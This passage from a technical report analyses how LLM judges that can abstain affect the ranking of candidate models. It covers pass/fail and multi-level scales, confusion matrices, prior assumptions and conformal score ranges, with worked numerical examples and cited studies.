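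The same calculation works with ratios. Only wrong answers fail, so the ratio of C's fails to D's equals the ratio of their shares of wrong answers. Only correct answers pass, so the ratio of D's passes to C's equals the ratio of their shares of correct answers. Write

$$r=\frac{f_C}{f_D}=\frac{1-\pi_C}{1-\pi_D},\qquad s=\frac{p_D}{p_C}=\frac{\pi_D}{\pi_C}.$$

Solving the two equations gives

$$\pi_C=\frac{1-r}{1-rs},\qquad \pi_D=s\,\pi_C.$$

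Here *r* is 0.24/0.40 = 0.6 and *s* is 0.30/0.42, or about 0.714, which again gives 0.7 and 0.5.

Dropping the abstentions and taking the pass rate among committed verdicts would give 0.42/0.66 = 0.636 for C and 0.30/0.70 = 0.429 for D. Every committed verdict is right, but both rates are too low because this judge abstains twice as often on correct answers as on wrong ones. High selective accuracy does not guarantee that the answers a judge commits on are representative of all the answers.

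This is a special case of a known result. In *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013) studied two unknown distributions that an observer sees only in two different mixtures. One application was a particle detector, where physicists cannot get a pure sample of neutrons or gamma rays, much as an evaluator here has no pure set of correct answers. They prove that the mixtures determine both the distributions and the proportions if the distributions are *mutually irreducible*, meaning that neither is a mixture containing some of the other. For a judge, the condition is that wrong answers sometimes receive a verdict that correct answers never do, and vice versa. A judge whose committed verdicts are all correct meets this condition if it commits to some answers of each kind. Their formulas reduce to the ones above when applied to C and D.

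Blanchard and colleagues also prove that, of all the solutions that fit the data, the mutually irreducible one makes the two distributions as different as possible. In the triangle, this solution is the longest segment that the line allows. The distance between the candidates is a smaller fraction of a longer segment, so this solution gives the smallest quality gap consistent with the verdicts. If constancy holds, the 20-point gap between C and D is therefore a lower limit, even if the judge makes mistakes when it commits.

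The opposite extreme is the shortest possible segment. Qi, van der Heijden and Prins (2025), in *Nonnegative matrix factorizations and related compositional models*, show that social scientists, geologists and computer scientists have studied this mixture problem under different names. With two components, the "inner extreme" solution puts them at the two most extreme observations, and the "outer extreme" solution puts them as far apart as they can go. For C and D, the inner solution would mean that C is always right and D always wrong. If we assume constancy but nothing about errors, C's true share could be anywhere from 40% to 100% and D's anywhere from 0 to 71% (calculated here). Assuming that committed verdicts are correct narrows each range to a single number.

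Sometimes the verdicts are inconsistent with that assumption. Suppose C has 24% fails and 42% passes, while another candidate has 20% fails and 30% passes. If both shared a matrix with no errors, the second candidate's lower rates would mean it had fewer wrong answers and also fewer correct ones, which is impossible because every answer is one or the other. The line through the two candidates leaves the triangle at one end through the edge where nobody abstains, so it can't reach both of the edges where the columns should be.

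### What happens when committed verdicts contain errors

Most judges are sometimes wrong even when they don't abstain. Suppose a judge fails 76% of wrong answers, abstains on 20% and passes 4%, and that it fails 3% of correct answers, abstains on 40% and passes 57%. About 5% of its pass/fail verdicts are then wrong. The method returns 0.695 for C and 0.515 for D, close to the true values of 0.7 and 0.5.

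The judge from the first section makes more mistakes. About one in ten of its committed verdicts is wrong. The table compares the three judges (all worked here):

| Errors among committed verdicts | True shares | Recovered from the line | Abstentions dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 and 0.50 | 0.70 and 0.50 | 0.64 and 0.43 |
| About 5% | 0.70 and 0.50 | 0.69 and 0.52 | 0.62 and 0.44 |
| About 10% | 0.80 and 0.60 | 0.77 and 0.62 | 0.82 and 0.68 |

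Errors push the recovered shares closer together, as the lower limit on the gap implies. Every estimate rises when the judge passes wrong answers and falls when it fails correct ones, so the two kinds of error partly cancel and make the last row look better than it should. The other judge described in the first section would produce the same verdicts from candidates with true shares of 75% and 50%. The method would still return 0.77 and 0.62, so the second estimate would be 12 points too high.

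The evaluator therefore needs to check some committed verdicts against trusted grades. If 100 checked passes include no wrong answers, the true error rate among passes is probably below 3%. The evaluator should also check fails. Checking only passes would make the judge with 5% errors look better than it is, because about 3% of C's passes are wrong but more than 8% of its fails are. The check should include answers from every candidate, since a judge can be reliable on one candidate and poor on another.

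Such checks matter because an abstention option doesn't prevent confident mistakes. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested 60 recent judges, each a different combination of model, prompt and settings, on classifying answers as accurate or not. Their accuracy averaged 96.5% and ranged from 92.7% to 98.3%. A judge that good might come close to perfect if it could decline the answers it found hardest, but only if those are the answers it gets wrong.

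An evaluator who can collect a few hundred trusted grades could estimate the whole confusion matrix and would not need the line. The line is more useful when there are only enough trusted grades to check that errors are rare.

### Why the method needs candidates that differ

Extending a line through two points magnifies any error in their positions, and the magnification grows as the points get closer together. Suppose the candidates' true shares are 0.62 and 0.58 instead of 0.7 and 0.5, and the judge makes no errors. The verdict frequencies are then (0.304, 0.324, 0.372) and (0.336, 0.316, 0.348), and the method still works with exact frequencies.

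If one percentage point of the first candidate's verdicts moves from pass to abstain, which is well within sampling noise for 1,000 answers, the estimates rise from 0.62 and 0.58 to 0.73 and 0.70. The same change to C's verdicts moves its estimates only from 0.70 and 0.50 to 0.71 and 0.52.

With 1,000 separately sampled answers from each candidate, a 95% interval for C's share would extend about seven points either way. For the better of the two close candidates, it would extend about 36 points either way, making the estimate nearly useless. Narrowing that interval to the width of C's would take about 28,000 answers per candidate (all figures calculated for this report).

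When candidates are close in quality, *r* and *s* are both nearly 1, so the estimate is one small number divided by another. The remedy is to include candidates of very different quality, such as a much weaker model, and fit one line through all of them. However, a much weaker model may write differently from the others, and the judge may have a different confusion matrix for it.

### Forced guesses compared with abstentions

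Whether an abstention option helps depends on what the judge would have done without it.

Abstention loses no information if the judge would otherwise have flipped a coin. An evaluator who wanted forced-choice data could flip a coin for each abstention and get verdicts with the same distribution. Forced verdicts can't be converted back into abstentions, because nobody can tell which ones were guesses. The same is true of a biased coin, as long as the chance of a pass doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct.

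If the guesses beat chance, abstaining discards some information, but forced choice has a cost too, because it mixes the guesses with the confident verdicts. A worked example can compare the two. Take the judge that makes no errors when it commits, and suppose that its confusion matrix is known. For a verdict type *v*, let *c*ᵥ and *w*ᵥ be its probabilities for correct and wrong answers, and γᵥ its overall frequency. The information that one verdict carries about π is

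$$I=\sum_v \frac{(c_v-w_v)^2}{\gamma_v},$$

and the number of answers needed for a given precision is proportional to 1/*I*. For a candidate with 60% correct answers, the requirements are:

| Format | Answers needed for the same precision |
|---|---|
| Judge abstains when unsure | 100 |
| Forced choice, guesses right 50% of the time | 159 |
| Forced choice, guesses right 70% of the time | 115 |
| Forced choice, guesses right 80% of the time | 99 |

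Here the judge's guesses have to be right about four times in five before forced choice is as good as abstention. The break-even point would differ for another judge and would be lower if the confident verdicts were less accurate.

Recording both the judge's abstention and which way it leans is better still. If the leaning is right 70% of the time, 96 answers are enough.

When the judge is a language model, the evaluator may be able to get its leaning without asking for it. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) describes a way to read a forced verdict from the probabilities that a judge model assigns to its next word. For comparisons of two answers, the method takes whichever label, "A" or "B", is more probable where the verdict belongs. These verdicts matched the models' written verdicts in 96.96% of cases, and each judge's accuracy differed by at most one percentage point between the two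 methods. An evaluator could let the judge abstain in its written verdict and also record the probabilities. However, the match was measured on all kinds of items, so it doesn't show how good the leanings are on answers a judge would decline to score.

Forced verdicts on unclear answers seem to contain more than noise. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, two judge designs that differed only in the model disagreed on 36.5% of ambiguous items, whereas two fair coins would disagree on half. But judges can also agree because they share a habit, such as passing unclear answers, that doesn't help the evaluator learn which answers are correct.

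The case for abstention is strongest when a judge's guesses favour some candidates. In the earlier example, C and D have true shares of 0.7 and 0.5. If a judge that can't abstain passes 20% of C's unclear answers but 80% of D's, because D writes more fluently, C's pass rate is 0.42 + 0.2 × 0.34 = 0.49 and D's is 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.54, so the worse candidate scores higher. Abstaining on those answers removes the bias from guessing. The remaining verdicts satisfy constancy, and C ranks above D again (worked here).

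The bias can also move into the abstentions. Suppose the judge still makes no errors when it commits, but is reluctant to pass C's terse correct answers and to fail D's fluent wrong ones. It passes only 40% of C's correct answers, compared with 60% of D's, and fails only 40% of D's wrong answers, compared with 80% of C's. It abstains on the rest. The verdicts are then:

| | Fail | Abstain | Pass |
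|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate C (π = 0.7) | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Candidate D (π = 0.5) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

D has more passes and fewer fails than C, so every method in this section ranks D first. The formula returns 0.75 for D and 0.70 for C. Every committed verdict is right, and the overall abstention rates are similar, at 48% and 50%. With only two candidates, an evaluator can't detect the problem from the verdicts (worked here) and would have to grade some of the abstained answers to find it.

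### The GPQA and MMLU-Pro experiments

Vossler and colleagues tested their approach on data in which judges could abstain. They ranked 18 candidate models on GPQA and 19 on MMLU-Pro. The judges used the multiple-choice rubric from the first section, in which 0 means "unsure".

The paper's statistical model treats "unsure" as a third verdict, so each judge is represented by a line segment in a triangle, as above. The model estimates separately how often a judge is unsure about correct answers and about wrong ones.

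The model is Bayesian. It starts from a *prior*, a statement of which confusion matrices are plausible, and updates it with the verdicts. The judges' matrices stay uncertain, and that uncertainty carries over into the ranks. The model can also relax constancy by letting a judge's matrix vary somewhat from one candidate to another. This matters on MMLU-Pro, where Fiedler found that a judge could tell right from wrong far better for one candidate than for another. The researchers changed the prior to see how much the ranks depended on such assumptions about the judges' matrices.

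Allowing for uncertainty about the judges raised the interval coverage, given as percentages in the first section, from 10 to 16 of 18 candidates on GPQA and from 9 to all 19 on MMLU-Pro (counts calculated here). The improvement is large, but each benchmark provides only one set of candidates, and their ranks are not independent, because if one candidate's rank is too high, another's must be too low.

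Across all their benchmarks, Vossler and colleagues conclude that rankings based only on model judges are robust on many datasets but not all. The earlier version of the paper also reports that the Bayesian method gave more accurate rankings and intervals that better reflected the uncertainty.

These experiments do not isolate the effect of abstention, because Vossler and colleagues did not run the same judges without the "unsure" option. The results therefore do not show whether forced choice would have made the rankings better or worse. The gain in interval coverage comes from comparing two ways of analysing the same verdicts. A direct test would have the same judges grade the same answers in both formats, then use the answer key to check how often the forced guesses were right and whether they favoured particular candidates.

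## Adding abstention to a scale with three or more levels

With pass/fail scoring, constancy and a better-than-chance judge are enough to identify which of two candidates is better. Vossler and colleagues prove in a second theorem that this guarantee fails on scales with three or more levels, even with constancy and unlimited verdicts. An abstention option restores the guarantee when the judge never gives a wrong score, but not in general.

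### How one kind of error can reverse a ranking

Suppose a judge scores mathematical proofs 0 if they are wrong, 1 if they are partly correct and 2 if they are correct. The first two rows of the table give the scores that candidates F and G receive, which are also the true scores if the judge is perfect. The last two rows give the true scores if the judge marks 20% of true 1s as 2 and makes no other mistakes (all calculations about F and G are worked here):

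| | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F, perfect judge | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 1.03 |
| G, perfect judge | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 1.05 |
| F, generous judge | 0.35 | 0.3375 | 0.3125 | 0.9625 |
| G, generous judge | 0.25 | 0.5625 | 0.1875 | 0.9375 |

G is better than F if the judge is perfect, but worse if the judge is generous. The generous judge gives a 1 to only 80% of the answers that deserve it. It gave a 1 to 45% of G's answers, so G's true share of 1s is 0.45 / 0.8, or 56.25%. The other 11.25% of G's answers deserved a 1 but received a 2. Correcting for this lowers F's mean by less because F has fewer 1s.

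Let *e* be the share of true 1s that the judge marks as 2. G's true mean minus F's is then

$$0.18\cdot\frac{1-2e}{1-e}-0.16,$$

which is zero when *e* is 0.1. G is better if the judge overmarks less than a tenth of the 1s, and F is better if it overmarks more. Every value of *e* from 0 to 0.4 fits the verdicts exactly, so collecting more of them can't settle the order.

Pass/fail scoring doesn't have this problem because errors only shrink the gap between candidates. With three levels, G has fewer 0s than F but also fewer 2s, so whether G is better overall depends on how many of the 2s are correct. If one candidate had both fewer 0s and more 2s, it would stay ahead at any rate of this kind of error up to 50%.

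The triangle from the pass/fail case also shows this, with its corners now standing for the three scores. The judge's three columns form a smaller triangle that must contain every candidate. Many triangles contain the same candidates, and changing the smaller triangle's shape can change which direction counts as better.

### Why abstention alone doesn't settle the order

If the judge may also abstain, each candidate has four verdict frequencies and becomes a point in a tetrahedron, a solid with four corners. The judge's three columns still form a flat triangle, and every candidate lies in its plane. Three candidates that are not on one line reveal the plane, but they don't show where in that plane the triangle's corners lie. (A fourth candidate can test constancy, because it must lie in the same plane.)

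If the judge abstains on 20% of answers at every level, F receives 28% 0s, 21.6% 1s and 30.4% 2s, while G receives 20%, 36% and 24%. These verdicts could have come from a judge whose scores are always right, in which case G is ahead, or from one that gives a 2 to a fifth of the answers it scores that deserve a 1, in which case F is ahead. The means are the same as in the table above.

Judges abstain 20% of the time for both candidates, so the abstention rate doesn't help the evaluator tell which is better. The evaluator has lost a fifth of the scores, and the results are as ambiguous as before.

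### When correct scores are enough

Now suppose that the judge never gives a wrong score but may abstain at a different rate at each level. If it scores a share *c*ₖ of the answers whose true score is *k*, then a candidate with a true share πₖ at that level receives that score with frequency *v*ₖ = *c*ₖπₖ. The true shares add up to 1, so

$$\sum_k \frac{v_k}{c_k}=1.$$

Each candidate supplies one such equation, and the judge has one unknown rate for each level, so three candidates are enough for a three-level scale and five for a five-level scale. The candidates must be in *general position*, meaning no candidate's list of score frequencies is a combination of the others' lists. Otherwise, one equation would follow from the others.

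To see this work, let F and G have the true shares that a perfect judge would find, and add a weaker candidate, H, with 50% 0s, 30% 1s and 20% 2s. The judge scores 50% of true 0s, 40% of true 1s and 80% of true 2s, and abstains on the rest:

| Candidate | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Abstain | Mean of committed verdicts | True mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.175 | 0.108 | 0.304 | 0.413 | 1.22 | 1.03 |
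| G | 0.125 | 0.180 | 0.240 | 0.455 | 1.21 | 1.05 |
| H | 0.250 | 0.120 | 0.160 | 0.470 | 0.83 | 0.70 |

Averaging the committed verdicts puts F ahead of G, even though every score is correct. Solving the three equations gives the judge's commitment rates at the three levels, which are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8. Dividing the frequency of each score by the rate for that level recovers the true shares, which put G ahead.

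F and G alone would not have been enough to determine the judge's scoring rates. Their verdicts would also fit a judge that scored 71% of true 0s, 41% of true 1s and 62% of true 2s, with true means of about 1.25 for F and 1.22 for G. H's verdicts rule out those rates, because H's true shares would then add up to only 90%.

The method needs a lot of data when candidates are close. For the 0.02 gap between F and G to be twice its standard error, the judge would need about 27,000 separately sampled answers from each candidate. If it could give every answer its true score, about 13,000 would be enough.

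### Why neighbouring grades cause trouble

The assumption that committed scores are never wrong is much harder to meet on a finer scale. In the example that reversed the order, marking 10% of true 1s as 2 was enough to erase G's lead. At that rate, only 3% of F's scores and 5% of G's would be wrong.

Real judges often miss by one grade. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, had three vision-language models grade 5,717 answers about images from 1 to 5. The models matched the human score on 32% to 34% of answers and came within one level on 70% to 76%. Only one person had scored each answer, so some of the mismatch may be human error. Rao and Callison-Burch report that, on six sets of graded texts, individual raters matched the rounded average of the other raters between 51% and 73% of the time. When people disagree this often, an evaluator can hardly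 establish that a judge's scores are free of errors.

An abstention option may not prevent some of these errors, because a judge can be confident when it gives a 4 to work that should get a 5. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) tested models on 597 drawings, graded from 0 to 5 on clinicians' scales, and found that they scored drawings at the extremes too close to the middle. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 5 to only 3 of the 100 drawings that should have received it. GPT-5 gave a 5 to 22 of them, and to 52 when the prompt included examples, but the pattern remained.

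A judge that recognises borderline answers can avoid errors by abstaining on them, but coverage falls with each extra grade. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the rubric divides that range into equal grades, and the judge's estimate of quality is never off by more than 0.05. To avoid every error, the judge must abstain whenever its estimate is within 0.05 of a border between grades. Each border therefore reduces coverage by 10 percentage points, leaving 90% with two grades, 80% with three, 60% with five and 10% with ten (calculated for this report).

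These abstentions also violate constancy, and so invalidate the equations above, if more of F's 1s than of G's lie near a border.

### Keeping the middle grade apart from abstention

A judge that can't abstain may use the middle grade to express doubt, as it could under the Omni-MATH rubric. *UQLM* (2025), a software package for measuring uncertainty in language models, has a scoring template that gives doubt a middle score by design. The judge chooses "incorrect", "uncertain" or "correct", which the package codes as 0, 0.5 and 1.

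Adding an abstention option helps only if the judge can tell it apart from the middle grade. A useful test is whether more information would change the verdict. A proof with a real gap stays partly correct however much the judge learns, so it deserves a 1. A proof that the judge can't follow might turn out to be a 0 or a 2, so the judge should abstain. The rubric can define the middle grade by features of the answer, and abstention by what the judge is missing. For proofs, it might read (wording proposed here):

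- **2:** Every step follows.
- **1:** The main idea works, but a step is missing or wrong. Name the step.
- **0:** The main idea fails.
- **Abstain:** You can't tell which of these descriptions fits. Name what you would need to know.

Asking the judge to name the faulty step makes it less likely to give a 1 out of doubt, because a judge that can't follow the proof will struggle to identify such a step.

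The rubric also needs a rule for a judge that can't decide between two adjacent scores. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of advice from language models, graders must choose the lower one. If they are torn between non-adjacent scores, such as 0 and 2, they must not guess and should flag the answer for adjudication. The lower-score rule preserves coverage by reserving abstention for serious doubt. However, it lowers the scores of candidates with many borderline answers, so the evaluator should record which scores came from the rule.

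Judges don't always use an abstention option as intended. In a test of 100 items with a four-point specificity scale, Rao and Callison-Burch found that a judge model returned "not applicable" for 16 items. The reference labels marked only 9 items that way, including 6 of the judge's 16, so the judge abstained wrongly on 10 items and missed 3 others.

It is unclear whether offering an abstention option improves the remaining scores. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted answer, with and without the option. The format without it was significantly more accurate on four of seven graded sets and never significantly less accurate. But the two formats also turned probabilities into scores differently, so the option itself may not explain the gap. The researchers also always told their judge models not to default to middle grades, so the effect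 of that instruction is unknown.

An unsure judge doesn't always give a middle score. Kumar and colleagues found that judges often gave the worst answers scores near 3, but in the 100-item test scores bunched at the top of the scale. Counting middle grades is therefore a poor way to find hidden abstentions. On a scale from 0 to 2, an evaluator could instead give the judge a reference solution and have it regrade a sample of the answers it scored 1. Answers that deserved partial credit should stay at 1, while those the judge hadn't understood should spread to 0 and 2.

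### Collapsing the scale to pass/fail

An evaluator could avoid the three-level problem by collapsing the scale to pass/fail, but this changes what the ranking measures. If only a 2 counts as a pass, a perfect judge puts F ahead of G by 38% to 30%. If a 1 also counts, G leads by 75% to 65%.

Collapsing the scale can also break constancy. The judge that marks a fifth of true 1s as 2 has the same error rates for both candidates on the three-level scale. But if only a 2 passes, true 0s and 1s both count as fails, and the judge wrongly passes a larger share of these fails when more of them are 1s. By this report's calculation, a candidate with 30% true 2s and 10% true 1s gets a pass rate of 32%, while one with 28% true 2s and 50% true 1s gets 38%. The pass/fail guarantee no longer applies, and the pass rates rank the candidates in the wrong order.

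Pass rates also don't show how far scores lie from the cutoff. *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) models each pass or fail as an unreported score that the judge compares with one cutoff. Stretching all the scores away from the cutoff, or squeezing them towards it, leaves every verdict unchanged. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the pass rate for a cutoff τ determines only (μ − τ)/σ.

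For example, with a cutoff of 0, normally distributed scores with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 have a pass rate of 69%, and so do scores with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. Adding a lower grade for scores below −1 distinguishes the two sets, because 7% of the first and 16% of the second fall into it (calculated for this report).

Cole tested this on a judge model that graded mathematics and science answers on seven criteria. Cole stretched the scores on one criterion at a time, producing 14 cases. All 14 stretches showed up in the verdicts when the scale had three grades, but none did when it was pass/fail. With 1,024 answers, a statistical test detected a 1.5-fold stretch at least 96.5% of the time. The stretches were artificial and the test used both exact score distributions, so a real evaluator should expect to detect stretches less often.

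Cole also constructed two cases that no finer scale can separate. Their three-grade verdicts were identical on all seven criteria, although their implied true accuracy differed by 18 percentage points. True quality improved in one case and fell in the other, but even in the second case the scores on every criterion rose just as they would for a better model. Cole therefore recommends checking gains against outside evidence as well as keeping at least three grades.

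That recommendation is compatible with Vossler and colleagues' theorem. Cole's result is about detecting that two score distributions differ, whereas ranking candidates also requires establishing which one is better. The three-level verdicts for F and G clearly differ, but the order of F and G still depends on the judge's errors.

### Modelling how a judge uses the scale

An evaluator who keeps the grades must decide how to combine them. Taking the mean assumes that moving from 0 to 1 is worth as much as moving from 1 to 2. Even with a perfect judge, F overtakes G if partial credit is worth less than 0.89 points. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that treating ordered grades as evenly spaced can reverse estimated effects, and that more data can't correct this.

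The paper instead recommends the many-facet Rasch model, a method from educational testing. In this model, a candidate with ability θ receives score *k* on an item with probability

$$P(\text{score}=k)\propto\exp\sum_{m=1}^{k}(\theta-\delta-\alpha-\tau_m),$$

where δ is the item's difficulty, α is the judge's severity and τₘ is the threshold for moving up to level *m*. The thresholds need not be evenly spaced, and the severity term stops a candidate from gaining merely because it had a lenient judge.

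*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a related model, partly because judges differ in how much of the scale they use. One judge may give all five scores on a five-point scale, while another gives only 3, 4 and 5, so its 3 is its lowest grade rather than a middle one.

A judge's use of the scale can also change with the prompt. Choi and colleagues made trivial edits to the prompt, such as typos, line breaks and synonyms, and measured how much each judge's grading varied between versions. They consider a value below 0.1 acceptable. For ratings of factual consistency on SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human scores from 1 to 5, the value was 0.05 for GPT-4o but 0.92 for GPT-4o mini. Thresholds estimated with one prompt may therefore not apply to another.

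These models make ranking easier by restricting how judges can err. A judge's confusion matrix on a five-level scale has 20 free entries, while the Rasch model describes the judge with one severity and four thresholds. The restriction excludes cases like F and G. If both candidates answer the same questions and face the same judge, the model implies that the more able one gets fewer 0s and more 2s. F has more 0s and more 2s than G, so no pair of abilities can fit. Such a pattern is a reason to distrust the model's ranking.

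### Returning a range of scores

A judge that can't choose between grades could return a range, which is a response set of neighbouring scores. Suppose the judge that was too generous to F and G returned "1 or 2" for the answers it would otherwise have scored too high, and scored the rest correctly. F's mean would then lie between 0.9625 and 1.03, and G's between 0.9375 and 1.05. These intervals overlap, so the evaluator can see that either F or G could have the higher mean.

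*Conformal prediction* turns a judge's single scores into ranges, using a *calibration set* of answers that people have also scored. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, used a simple version on SummEval. They measured the distance between the judge's score and the human score for each calibration answer, then chose *q* so that about 90% of these distances were no larger than *q*. Each new answer's range included every score within *q* of the judge's. If *q* is 1, a score of 4 becomes the range 3 to 5.

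If the new answers come from the same population as the calibration set, the range contains the human score at least 90% of the time. This rate is an average over all answers, so it may be lower for difficult ones.

The ranges in this experiment were often too wide to be useful. With four judge models, they contained about 3 of the 5 scores for relevance and 3 to 4.5 for coherence. For fluency and factual consistency, they contained 4.5 to 5 scores, which is close to abstaining on every answer.

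Gupta and Kumar propose accepting a score if its range contains at most two values and considering human review if it contains all five. They report a correlation of 0.58 between the width of the range and the size of the error across all judges and criteria, but within single criteria the correlation was between −0.01 and 0.34. Their method uses the same *q* for every answer graded by one judge on one criterion, so the width depends only on how close the judge's score is to either end of the scale. If *q* is 1, a score of 5 gets a range of two values and a score of 3 gets a range of three, however difficult the answer was to grade. Width is therefore better evidence about which criteria a judge scores badly than about which answers it should decline to score.

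Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, got much narrower ranges from the same benchmark. They used the probability that the judge assigned to each possible score, and learned from the calibration set how those probabilities relate to human scores. With GPT-4o mini as the judge and one of their better methods, the ranges were 0.69 points wide for factual consistency and 0.92 for fluency, with interval coverage close to 90%. Gupta and Kumar's ranges for these criteria covered almost the whole scale with the same judge.

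The likely explanation is that nearly all the summaries were fluent. A method that learns this from the calibration set can predict a high score every time and be right, even if the judge contributes little. A narrow range can therefore reflect uniform answers rather than a discerning judge. Gupta and Kumar's method, by contrast, centres each range on the judge's own score, so a judge that is too harsh produces wide ranges.

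The width of the range also depends on the type of task. Kumar and colleagues applied conformal prediction to their image tasks, where the widest possible range was 4 points. For one model, the ranges averaged 2.08 points wide on questions about aesthetics and 3.50 on infographics.

These methods allow only contiguous ranges, which *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) prefers to arbitrary sets because they respect the order of the grades. A range suits a judge that is unsure whether an answer is a 3 or a 4. But a judge that considers an answer either a 1 or a 5, depending on whether a key fact is true, would have to include the 2, 3 and 4 that it has ruled out. That judge should return the set {1, 5} or abstain and give a reason.

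Sheng and colleagues also suggest using the midpoint of a range as the score, and found that midpoints agreed better with human scores than the judge's raw scores did. This makes sense for narrow ranges, but the midpoint of 1 to 5 is 3. If an evaluator averages midpoints from ranges that wide, items the judge could not place on the scale are counted as middle grades.

### Using prior knowledge about the judge

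The remaining option is to keep a flexible confusion matrix and put a prior on it. For F and G, the prior needs to cover how often the judge marks a true 1 as 2. If every rate from 0 to 20% seems equally likely, F and G are about equally likely to be the better one, however many verdicts the evaluator collects. If the rate is almost certainly below 5%, G is better.

This narrows down what the evaluator needs to check. If the judge's only serious fault is overmarking answers that deserve a 1, trusted grades for those answers are far more useful than trusted grades for a random sample. If the judge marks 3 out of 100 such answers as 2, its true rate of making this error is probably below 9%, which favours G (calculated here).

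Vossler and colleagues' prior describes where a judge's columns are likely to lie relative to one another and leaves their absolute positions fairly open, because the ranking depends on the relative positions. They found that changing one setting for judge quality hardly affected the rankings, and suggest this is because the verdicts already limit how good the judges could be. But their theorem implies that verdicts alone can't always do this, so the stability may partly reflect assumptions shared by all the priors they tried.

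### Results on MT-Bench, Omni-MATH and SummEval

The earlier version of Vossler and colleagues' paper tested the method on three tasks with more than two levels. MT-Bench contains conversations and TL;DR contains summaries, both with human scores as the standard of truth. Omni-MATH uses the three-grade mathematics rubric. Each cell below gives the correlation between the estimated and true ranks, followed by the interval coverage of 95% intervals for those ranks:

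| Method | MT-Bench | TL;DR | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.97, 100% | 0.89, 73% | 0.76, 54% |
| Bayesian, with constancy | 1.00, 100% | 0.89, 92% | 0.77, 56% |
| Bayesian, constancy relaxed | 1.00, 100% | 0.91, 92% | 0.75, 72% |

The Bayesian method mainly improved the intervals and hardly changed the accuracy of the rankings. On Omni-MATH, it improved the intervals only when the researchers relaxed the constancy assumption, and relaxing it much further brought interval coverage to 90%. Omni-MATH was also the only dataset where changing this assumption noticeably affected the rankings.

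The true scores for Omni-MATH are less reliable than those for the other two tasks. They came from a judge model that graded the answers again, this time with the reference solution. Any error that the judge made both with and without the reference would therefore count as correct.

On SummEval, Gupta and Kumar compared the models' coherence rankings of eight summarising systems with human rankings. GPT-4o mini's ranking agreed with the human one on the equivalent of 24 of the 28 pairs of systems, but Mistral Small's agreed on only 15, barely better than chance. These rankings came from direct comparisons of summaries rather than grades, so they show how much the choice of judge matters but don't test the three-level theorem.

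None of these experiments shows what abstention does on a scale with more than two levels. Vossler and colleagues offered it only on the two-level tasks, GPQA and MMLU-Pro. Their MT-Bench result shows that a ranking can still be accurate with more levels, though the candidates there were far apart, and even a simple average of the judges' scores ranked them almost perfectly. On TL;DR, where the candidates were closer together, the rankings were much less certain.

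## Checking that judges abstain on the right answers

An abstention option improves a judge's verdicts only if the judge uses it on answers it would otherwise have scored wrongly. A judge that abstains at random loses coverage without becoming more accurate. The evaluator can't tell from the abstention rate whether the judge is abstaining on the right answers, and so has to find out how it would have scored the ones it declined.

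### Grading the same answers with and without the option

The direct test requires a sample of answers whose true scores the evaluator knows. The judge grades the sample twice, first with the option to abstain and then without it. The evaluator then compares how often the judge's scores in the second run were right for the answers it declined in the first run and for those it scored.

Suppose two judges each grade 1,000 answers pass or fail. Each abstains on 200 answers when it can, and each gets 820 right when it must score them all (numbers invented here):

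| | Forced verdicts right on answers it declined | Forced verdicts right on answers it scored |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 1: the option works | 110 of 200 (55%) | 710 of 800 (89%) |
| Judge 2: the option doesn't work | 164 of 200 (82%) | 656 of 800 (82%) |

Judge 1 abstains on a fifth of the answers and avoids half of the 180 errors it makes when forced to score every answer. It loses little by abstaining, because its forced verdicts on the answers it skips are barely better than chance. Judge 2 also abstains on a fifth of the answers but avoids only a fifth of its errors, as it would by abstaining at random.

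A judge can also fall between these two. If its forced verdicts were right on 75% of the answers it declined and 95% of those it scored, it would be abstaining on harder answers but also discarding many correct verdicts.

Abstentions are often rare, so a random sample may contain too few of them. Checking equal numbers of declined and scored answers is more efficient. For judge 1, checking 200 random answers would estimate the gap between the two groups with a standard error of about 8 points. Checking 100 of each would reduce that to about 6 (calculated here).

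The evaluator should also check whether adding the option to abstain changed the scores the judge still gives. Some scores will change by chance. In a spot check by Rao and Callison-Burch, the judge model GPT-5.6 Luna graded 82 items twice with the same prompt and gave the same verdict on 71. Grading a small sample twice in one of the two formats shows how much variation to expect.

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, ran a similar test on models that answered questions instead of grading them. They gave three commercial models 1,000 logic questions, each with "true" or "false" as its correct answer. When they added "Unknown" as an option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and the share of questions answered correctly fell by 19.8 percentage points. The researchers then removed the option and repeated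 the questions that the models had answered with "Unknown". The models got about 66% of them right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Ling and colleagues attribute these abstentions to bias rather than an inability to answer, but that explanation is incomplete. A rough calculation from their averages puts forced accuracy on the questions the models didn't decline at about 86%, so the models did tend to decline questions they found harder. Even so, they gave up about two correct answers for every wrong one they avoided.

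### When the judge lacks knowledge

Physicians sometimes decline to grade an answer because it is outside their expertise. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) examined whether judge models do the same. They collected five models' answers to 3,800 questions from German medical flashcards, 19,000 in all. Ten physicians shared the grading, and nine judge models each graded every answer. Judges could mark an answer correct or incorrect, or abstain if they lacked the expertise to grade it confidently. All of them saw a reference answer.

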